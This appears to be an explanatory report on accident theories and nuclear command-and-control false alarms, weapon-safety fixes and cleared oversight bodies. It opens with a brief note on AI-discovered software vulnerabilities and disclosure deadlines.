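
AI systems now find software flaws quickly, so RAND's figures may be out of date. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited an average of 11 previously undisclosed flaws a month, up from 8 in 2025. If rivals can search the same software with similar AI systems, a flaw is less likely to stay secret, which weakens the case for keeping it. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change its process for keeping flaws secret.

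So far, the government has done more about flaws that other people find. Under an executive order, it set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which checks reports of AI-discovered flaws, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers. Companies take part voluntarily (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Experts told Geller (2026) that the government had oversold the clearinghouse, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

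Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, plans to give manufacturers less time before it publishes them. It will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

Faster disclosure also helps attackers, who read the announcements. In one case in 2026, within four days of disclosure, attackers exploited a flaw that an AI agent had found. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to study repairs and work out how to attack computers that don't have them yet. A shorter deadline may get repairs written sooner, but a hospital that needs two months to install one will still be exposed during that time.

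## What does nuclear command and control show about the two main theories of accidents?

Most of the hazards described so far had a remedy that somebody could have applied in time. Mayak could have bought narrower vessels earlier, and the Patriot office could have told crews to restart their computers. Researchers disagree about whether an organisation can find and remove enough such hazards to prevent serious accidents in a very complicated system. Supporters of normal accident theory think it can't, while supporters of high-reliability theory think a few organisations come close.

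Supporters of both theories have argued over nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, computers, telephone lines and officers through which a government detects an attack and orders a nuclear strike. No such network has started a war by accident, but several have given false warnings of attack.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at Three Mile Island and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted technologies by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly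 affects many others, so operators have little time to step in.

The stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island illustrate both properties. The interaction was complex because a valve, a misleading gauge and a sensible-looking decision combined in a way nobody expected. Davis-Besse was at low power, so its operators had time to find the open valve before it did much harm, but Three Mile Island had much less room for delay.

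Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, however rare they are. In his view, better management does not solve the problem because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs strict central control, since there is no time to improvise, but a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening.

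High-reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, chiefly Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few disasters, including two aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. The blog post *High reliability organizations* lists what these organisations seemed to have in common: leaders who put safety first, backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and a habit of learning from near misses.

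| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Backups add complexity, can fail together and encourage people to take risks | Backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts |
| Discipline | Drill prepares people only for the problems somebody foresaw | Training and a shared culture let people act correctly without waiting for orders |
| Learning | Causes are unclear, and people who might take the blame shape the explanation | Accidents, near misses and simulations steadily reduce the danger |

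### Why two backups may not be better than one

The disagreement about redundancy comes down to arithmetic. Suppose that two warning channels each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 uses. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables both channels. Shared causes then account for a joint failure rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The channels can still fail together by coincidence, which adds 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or roughly once in 1,000 uses. A small amount of dependence has made the pair about ten times worse.

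Adding a third channel hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three. Three fully independent channels would all fail once in a million uses, but with the shared cause the rate is still about once in 1,000. Halving the number of shared causes would help much more than adding a channel, though engineers first have to know what those causes are.

A real case of this kind happened on 24 November 1961, when Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, lost contact with several radar sites and the headquarters that analysed their signals at the same moment. PrivacyTools' *Nuclear close calls* explains that the lines were supposed to be independent, so officers thought they were seeing either a very unlikely coincidence or an attack. They prepared the whole ready force for take-off. The lines actually all ran through a single relay station in Colorado,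 which had failed.

Warning systems pose another difficulty because they can either raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Suppose that each of two independent sensors has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week. If officers respond to either sensor, they will get a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If they wait for both to agree, they will get one in only 0.01% of weeks, but they will miss a real attack whenever either sensor misses it. The American system used satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that track the missile, partly so that a single natural phenomenon would not trigger false alarms in both.

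### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to compare the two theories. He chose American nuclear forces because high reliability seemed as likely there as anywhere, which made them a hard case for Perrow's theory. The forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to put safety first, and they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

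He found a series of near misses, many from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American forces were at their highest state of alert. On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wrongly wired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they had reason to think war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

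According to a passage from Sagan in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a long-range Atlas missile was awaiting a test flight at Vandenberg, a missile base in California, when the crisis began. SAC put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. The test crew then launched its missile on schedule, early on 26 October, and nobody reconsidered how a launch from that base might look to Moscow. The Soviet Union had no satellites to watch for launches, so it may never have noticed. But each unit at Vandenberg had followed its orders correctly, and discipline offered no protection because the danger came only from the combination of their actions.

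Discipline broke down at Malmstrom, a Montana base where crews were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service. The rules required launch equipment and codes to be kept apart so that no single crew could fire a missile. There were too few guards to move the items between sites, so officers stored them together, and for a time one crew could probably have launched a missile on its own.

The most alarming warning came on 28 October. The Air Force had hastily turned a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba. Its operators were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from the island just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a real missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. The other radars that should have checked the report were not working. Officers learned that it was false when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

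High-reliability theorists can point out that nobody retaliated based on a single report. But the redundancy has already failed if the only safeguard left is waiting to see whether a city explodes.

### The bomber at Thule

The radar at Thule in Greenland was the most important source of warning of a Soviet missile attack across the Arctic. In October 1960 it picked up echoes from the moon and reported them as missiles. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could check whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had broken.

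This worked in the communications failure of 1961, when the crew of an aircraft already overhead reported no sign of an attack. But the bombers also carried nuclear weapons, to be ready for war. On 21 January 1968, cushions near a heating vent caught fire in a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The crew bailed out, one of them died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

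Sagan asked what SAC would have seen if there had been a nuclear explosion. A blast near the base could have destroyed the radar and its communications. It would also have destroyed the bomber, whose crew were supposed to tell SAC whether a loss of contact with the base had an innocent cause. Sensors installed to detect nuclear explosions might have reported one. Every independent source of warning would have pointed to a Soviet attack on Thule, when the actual cause was a fire in a cushion aboard the bomber.

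The chance of this was small, because the bombs had safety devices designed to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash. Even so, Thule is Sagan's best evidence. He shows how a safeguard against false warnings could have caused a false warning, without assuming that anybody was careless about the radar. After the crash, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert. That was a better remedy than adding another backup, since an unarmed aircraft could watch the radar just as well.

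### A test program and a faulty chip

By 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, was collecting warnings by computer and passing them to SAC and the Pentagon. Early on 9 November its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war took off without the president aboard. Minuteman launch crews also received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

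According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), software for simulating an attack was running on one of NORAD's computers as part of a test, and its output somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests and had been refused for lack of funds.

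Satellites and radars showed no missiles, so officers soon dismissed the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made people more willing to doubt the warning. The best-known part of the story comes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who later described being woken that night and told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Notes made at the time by his military assistant, William Odom, have since raised doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

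In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but the next alarm had a different cause.

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 in the morning SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers could see no missiles and had no way of seeing what their own equipment was sending.

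SAC's bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains why the officers quickly concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no military sense, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a formal conference of senior officers, partly to make sure that everybody knew the alarm was over. But calling this conference automatically triggered other preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

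Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and some SAC crews started their engines again. This time officers handled it without a formal threat conference, according to Odom's memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

The corrections dealt with each weakness as it came to light:

| Weakness | Correction |
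|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on the computers that carried live warnings | A separate testing facility away from the mountain |
| Fighters took off on the first unconfirmed warning in November | None took off in June |
| Line checks looked like attack messages containing zeros | A different format that reports only the state of the line |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and programs to check them for errors |
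| SAC alerted its bombers at any sign of attack | In most conditions, its duty officer first compares NORAD's data with the sensors |

NORAD dealt with the first two after the alarm of November 1979 and the other three after June 1980. It also switched temporarily to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive. Different equipment is less likely to share a fault, so the switch directly addressed the risk of common-mode failure.

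GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that the failures of November and June had been preventable. That counts against Perrow in one respect, since he reserved "system accident" for failures nobody could have foreseen. NORAD's staff had foreseen the danger of testing on live computers and had asked for the money to avoid it. The chip failure fits his theory better. Engineers expect chips to fail, but this one mattered only because someone had chosen a convenient format for a routine message.

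### How often people corrected the machines

Officers at the command posts held a missile display conference, the lowest level of consultation, whenever a sensor detected something that needed explaining. If the threat still looked possible, they called a threat assessment conference and brought in more senior people. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted them:

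| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of high-reliability theory can cite this table as strong evidence. Of 147 possible threats, only four went to the next level, and none reached the president. One of the four, in March 1980, began when a Soviet submarine missile on a training flight seemed to be heading for an area that included Alaska and Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the conference had ended within five minutes and the procedures had worked well.

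Odom had reacted differently to an earlier alarm, on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a release of documents from the Carter presidential library, reports that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. The procedures worked that night too, but they depended on someone who had just woken up.

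The table lists 147 possible threats and no mistaken attack conference, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a mistake is 3/147, or about 2% per alarm. At roughly 100 such alarms a year, even a chance of one in 1,000 would probably lead to a mistake within about ten years. Eighteen months without a mistake are therefore weak evidence of safety. The decades since then are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the true chance was lower than one in 1,000, provided that similar alarms continued at a similar rate. No comparable count for recent decades seems to be public.

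The two senators concluded that the United States had been nowhere near war in June 1980, because trained people judged every warning. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, also relied on what he called "human safeguards", though he warned President Carter to expect another false alert. This safeguard is real, but how well it works depends on the circumstances. During a crisis, officers expect an attack, and the enemy's forces may be moving in response to their own alert.

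### Moscow, 1983

A Soviet officer had to make this judgement at a much worse time. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, a new warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

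Petrov was not certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radars detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached the satellite's sensors at an unusual angle and looked like rocket engines. The Soviet Union later added satellites in other orbits to view the same place from a different angle.

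High-reliability theorists would see Petrov as an expert who was free to reject his instruments' readings. But he was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses unusually well, and he later said that other officers on the rota might have passed the alarm on. His part is also easy to exaggerate, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors would have had their own chance to doubt the report.

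### The replies to Sagan

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues raise an obvious objection to normal accident theory in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Perrow placed nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled technologies, yet no weapon had exploded by accident in more than 60 years. They say that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof either that we have been lucky or that the defences work well.

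La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that the two theories were not really rivals. He said that he and his colleagues had described how certain organisations work so well, and had never promised that any organisation could avoid accidents for ever. Their earlier work supports this well. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, first published in 1987, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) began by accepting that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory, and they wanted to explain the exceptions.

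If La Porte is right, Sagan was testing a stronger claim than the one the Berkeley group had made about a few well-run operations, such as aircraft carriers. Sagan's evidence would still matter, because government officials make the stronger claim when they tell the public that a nuclear accident cannot happen.

Other readers thought Sagan had made his case. Perrow, whose theory the book supported, admired it. The sociologist Lee Clarke wrote in *Sociological Forum* that Sagan's stories drove "a wooden stake through the heart" of rational theories of nuclear deterrence. Those theories assume that leaders will avoid a war that would destroy them, but a leader who believes a false warning could follow the same reasoning and start a war.

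Leveson, a software safety engineer, and her colleagues criticise both schools. They think Perrow defined his terms vaguely and classified whole industries, although one power station can be much more tightly coupled than another. He placed mining and oil refining, which have poor safety records, in safer categories than airliners, which are very safe.

They also doubt that the Berkeley group studied the right organisations. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, keeping aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send a pilot elsewhere. A warning centre cannot delay or divert a missile that appears to be fifteen minutes away, so what works on a carrier may not work there.

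Dulac and colleagues add that almost any organization would meet Roberts's definition. A dangerous plant could fail at any second of the day, so even one that has an accident every month will soon have had tens of thousands of chances to fail. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

Their most useful criticism is that Perrow was right that redundancy adds complexity, but wrong to treat it as the main way to make a system safer. He often cited the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Instead of adding backups, engineers can often remove the hazard or simplify the design. The narrow vessels that prevented chain reactions at Mayak removed a hazard, as did the decision to take nuclear weapons off the bombers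 near Thule. Neither measure required anyone to predict every way an accident might begin.

### What would prove either theory wrong?

Perrow's theory is hard to refute because he did not say when an accident would happen, and any safe record could still end in one. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to Perrow in the journal *Human Relations*, describes his view that such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices. If that means only that the chance is never zero, no record could contradict it, and an engineer could learn very little from it.

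The record of accidental nuclear explosions cannot settle the matter either. There have been none in the 81 years since 1945, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/81 a year, or about one every 27 years. A rate close to that would be intolerable, but the yearly count alone cannot yet rule it out.

Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex each technology was partly from how many accidents it had. If so, the accidents would automatically confirm his theory. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness, because researchers picked organisations for their good records and then looked for what those organisations had in common. If one of them has a disaster, researchers can stop classing it as a high-reliability organisation.

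Researchers could test both theories more fairly. Engineers could rate the complexity and coupling of individual designs without knowing their accident records. Perrow's theory would be weakened if the most complex and tightly coupled designs had no more system accidents than simpler ones that handle similar hazards. To test high-reliability theory, researchers could choose organisations by their training, backups and reporting, and then track their accidents. If those organisations did no better than others doing the same work, the practices would not be making them safer.

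Near misses offer a quicker test than accidents because there are more of them. If high-reliability theory is right, an organisation should respond to a false alarm by correcting the whole class of fault, and alarms should become rarer. If Sagan is right, it should replace the faulty chip, blame the technician and have more unexpected alarms. NORAD did something in between. It changed its message formats and rules as well as the chip, but only after each fault had appeared.

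Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, accepts the criticism that Perrow relied too heavily on technology to explain accidents, but looks for a more valuable argument elsewhere in Perrow's book. Sagan also looks beyond technology, attributing organisations' failure to learn mostly to people protecting themselves.

### Secrecy and self-interest

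*Limits of safety* (1995), a scientific-meeting summary of Sagan's argument, gives three reasons why safety in nuclear organisations is limited: backups hide common-mode failures, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and members' "parochial interests" restrict what they learn from accidents. The summary does not list secrecy, which Sagan treats in his book as a separate obstacle to learning, along with unclear causes, the politics of blame and false reporting.

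Self-interest is a separate problem from secrecy. The alarm of November 1979 was in the newspapers within two days, but officials still protected themselves. They told reporters that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify senior officials, and they gave foreign allies a wrong explanation of why the fighters had taken off. When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD, the officers briefing him avoided discussing how its computers were connected to a wider military network that was already under criticism. Classification cannot account for that omission, because Hart sat on the Senate's armed services committee and the officers were briefing him on a secret system.

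Secrecy did more to hide the incidents of 1962, which remained almost unknown for many years. The false missile over Tampa that year and the false attack of 1979 both came from test data that people or computers took for real. Publishing the first incident would not necessarily have prevented the second, because NORAD had received the Tampa report itself, and in the 1970s its staff knew that they needed a separate computer for tests but lacked the money. If Congress had known about the 1962 incidents, it might have been harder to refuse them the money.

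Openness towards auditors had not been enough to get NORAD's computers fixed. GAO published criticisms of them in 1978, but later wrote that nobody had acted effectively on its recommendations and that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the false attack appeared on its screens. The corrections came after a frightening night, newspaper stories and a complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. We cannot tell how much the publicity contributed to the corrections beyond the effect of the fright itself.

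Secrecy can also make it easier for people to act in their own interest. In *Implementing Change*, Zegart (2011) notes that specialists in any large organisation struggle to understand what other departments are doing, which sociologists call "structural secrecy". Classification makes this worse because a colleague who might spot a problem may not be allowed to look, which leaves fewer people to contradict an official who wants to blame a technician.

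Petrov's treatment suggests how this worked on the Soviet side. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping up the logbook during the alarm. He later said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people who had designed the satellite system. The Soviet public knew nothing of the alarm, so no one outside could ask why the system had gone into service in that state. The story became widely known only in the 1990s.

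The American corrections did not end the false warnings. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the known causes but that the false events "have not stopped". Congress had recommended quarterly progress reports on modernising the system, and GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

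## Could critics with security clearances replace public scrutiny?

A program that hides its work from the public can still show it to a few people with security clearances and let them look for faults. Some of these critics are engineers inside the program, and others sit on outside panels. The longest well-documented test of this idea is the American effort to keep nuclear bombs from exploding by accident. Government engineers understood the main danger by about 1971 and had worked out a remedy, but in the spring of 1990 bombers were still on alert with missiles that lacked it.

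### Locks for the bombs in Europe

The sociologist Fred Iklé studied the risk of accidental nuclear explosions while at RAND in the 1950s, when it worked mainly for the Air Force. He recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that a single airman could sometimes have reached a weapon and set it off. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors that keep a bomb from firing until it has been through the acceleration or pressure changes of a real flight.

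Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, helped get the locks adopted. In December 1960 he toured bases in Europe with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the bomb program for Congress. At one base in West Germany he saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, and the only American guarding them was a young soldier with a rifle. Agnew went to Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, and its engineers showed the committee a coded lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

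That took 18 months, which is very quick for this subject. The danger was easy to picture, and Agnew had a cheap remedy for it. His listeners had toured the same bases and could take the matter to the president.

### Burnt circuit boards

A lock stops an unauthorised person, but it doesn't help much in a fire or a crash. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps it would have followed over a target. It did not explode because a crew-controlled switch was still set to safe. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, thought this one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In many weapons of the time, such switches were operated by a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, which a loose wire could also supply as the aircraft broke up.

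On 17 January 1966 another B-52, carrying four hydrogen bombs, collided with its tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland.

In 1968, the year of the crash at Thule, the military committee that dealt with the AEC set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. It had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident.

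Nobody could check the second limit by counting accidents. The Pentagon later listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion is 3/32, or about 9% per accident. Some of the 32 involved bombs without their nuclear core, so even 9% is too low. Showing that the chance was below one in a million would have taken about 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion. In 1990 the physicist Ray Kidder told a congressional chairman, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, that the nuclear safety record had been "perfect". He was right, but a much more dangerous stockpile could easily have had the same record.

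Engineers therefore had to find out how the safety devices failed. In 1968 Sandia created a nuclear safety department under William Stevens, and Stan Spray led a group there that tested weapon parts under abuse. The group found that a circuit board, which normally insulates its wires from each other, can char in a fire and start to conduct electricity. Melting solder can also connect wires that designers had kept apart. So one fire could defeat several switches at once, a common-mode failure that earlier safety estimates had largely missed.

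The remedy has two main parts. The first is a barrier around the components that set off the explosion, which lets electricity through only after it receives a long, unusual signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. The second is a component inside the barrier that the bomb cannot explode without. Designers choose one that fails early in a fire, well before the barrier does, so the bomb should stop working before it becomes dangerous.

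Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended a conventional explosive that fire or impact is much less likely to set off. Using this explosive makes another accident like the one at Palomares less likely.

### Sixteen years of warnings

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and reviewed the safety of the existing stockpile. Within months he had told his superior, Glenn Fowler, that the weapons carried by aircraft needed the new devices. The main steps after that were:

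| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Peurifoy and Fowler brief the AEC, and Fowler warns it in a letter that the older aircraft weapons need refitting or retirement |
| 1975 | Sandia starts showing visitors a burnt circuit board |
| 1976 | The first bombs with the new safety devices enter service |
| 1979 | The first bombs with both the devices and the safer explosive enter service |
| 1985 and 1988 | Two government reviews examine the problem |
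| May 1990 | Newspapers report it, and the Senate holds a hearing |
| June 1990 | The defence secretary takes the suspect missile off alert bombers |
| December 1990 | An expert panel reports to the House of Representatives |

By 1990 more than 5,000 people had attended the burnt-board briefings. The engineers had therefore noticed the hazard, reported it and explained it to almost everyone with a clearance and a reason to care, but the process stalled when repairs had to be paid for.

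New bombs had the safety devices about five years after Sandia worked out the principles. It was harder to win support for refitting old weapons because that took money and attention from new ones. The most worrying old weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. The Air Force planned to replace it, so an expensive repair always looked like poor value, but the replacement kept being delayed. The clean safety record also made the engineers' case for refitting sound theoretical.

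In September 1980 a B-52 armed with these missiles caught fire while on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota. It burned for about three hours, and a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. In a closed hearing in 1988, Roger Batzel, who had run the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, told senators that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

### What moved the decision in 1990

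By the spring of 1990, the weapons laboratories were recommending that the Air Force keep the missile off bombers on runway alert. They also wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. The press learned of both in May.

Energy Department officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 May that some warheads had had safety problems but all were now safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance. The department's most senior weapons official then conceded that the missile would "probably" come off alert. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it off alert in June.

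The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile appointed three physicists with long experience of secret work: Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes. Their *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990) describes the missile's removal as a step the government had already taken to reduce the risk of scattering plutonium or even causing a nuclear explosion. The panel therefore did not cause the withdrawal, although it often gets the credit. The panel's full report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), also records which recommendations from the 1985 and 1988 reviews the government had adopted.

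Cheney acted more than 15 years after Fowler's letter but only about two weeks after the newspaper stories. Publicity alone does not explain the difference, because the reporters had not found the fault themselves. They had learned what the laboratories were recommending, and the laboratories were relying on work that no outsider could have done.

The timing also helped. The Berlin Wall had fallen the previous November, so the Air Force gave up much less by taking missiles off alert than it would have in 1974. In September 1991 President Bush took all the bombers off alert. The campaign group Los Alamos Study Group wrote in 1995 that the government had mostly dealt with the Drell panel's concerns, and its *Nuclear Weapons Safety* credits much of this to the retirement of old weapons.

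### Standing committees

The Drell panel also wanted a permanent committee to advise on weapon safety. According to Hansard's *Nuclear weapon safety*, a British minister told Parliament that the proposed body would do a similar job to Britain's own nuclear weapons safety committee. The United States already had several standing bodies of cleared experts, but they had quite different powers:

| | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | JASON | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
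|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1947; permanent by law since 1957 | 1960 | 1988 |
| Subject | Civilian reactors | Whatever its government sponsors ask about | Safety at nuclear weapons plants |
| Access | Reactor designs under review | What the sponsor provides | By law, whatever the board considers necessary |
| Independence | The regulator appoints its members | Chooses its own members but needs sponsors | The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them |
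| Power to compel | None | None | Can subpoena evidence; the Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them |
| Publication | Publishes its licence reviews | The sponsor decides | Publishes reports, without secret material |

An early dispute shows how much publication matters. In June 1956 the reactor committee told the AEC that nobody knew enough to be sure the planned Fermi reactor in Michigan could run safely at its site. The AEC kept the report from the public and approved construction that August. But an AEC commissioner had told Congress about the warning, and in 1957 Congress made the committee a statutory body and required it to publish such reports.

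On 17 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, published a rule limiting the committee to the reviews that the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals. It will also lose its right to propose a new safety rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The commission says the change will focus the experts on new designs and serious safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Ending automatic reviews is reasonable for routine renewals. Losing the right to an answer matters more, because that right let the committee raise problems the commission had not asked about.

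JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists who spend their summers on government questions, many of them secret. Its members have university jobs, so they can give unwelcome advice without risking their livelihoods, but they have no right to publish it or to choose the question. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its long-standing contract with the group, which continued because the Energy Department's weapons agency took over as a sponsor.

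### The weapons plants' safety board

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board after years of alarming news from the plants and pressure from workers and neighbours. In this case, public scrutiny led to the creation of a body of cleared critics. The board oversees the factories and laboratories, not the design of the weapons, so Peurifoy's warnings about old bombs would have been largely outside its remit.

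The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats. On 1 July 2025 it had two members, and it told Congress that the Energy Department had refused it nothing in the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). In January 2026 it still reported no formal refusals but complained of delays (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). By July Patricia Lee was the only member left, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026). One member cannot issue formal recommendations, the board's main tool. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaigning blog nuclear-news, blames administrations of both parties for leaving the seats empty.

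On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials told their field offices not to give the board drafts of safety rules. They also told staff to send headquarters any request that might exceed the board's powers before answering it. They argued that the board only gives advice, while the department is responsible for the plants and needs to protect its internal discussions.

In a letter that April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board replied that the law entitles it to whatever it considers necessary for its work. The board has the better argument about access to drafts. The department had taken its current position in 2018, and Congress responded by amending the law to confirm that the board may see internal deliberations, provided it doesn't publish them. The department has a stronger case when it says that the safety of the weapons themselves is not the board's job, but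 the same clause of the law entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its own work.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress on 10 July that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. It called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history". The department had stopped the board's staff from joining a regular call about safety at the weapons sites. It had also withheld schedules for hazardous plutonium experiments in Nevada and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons.

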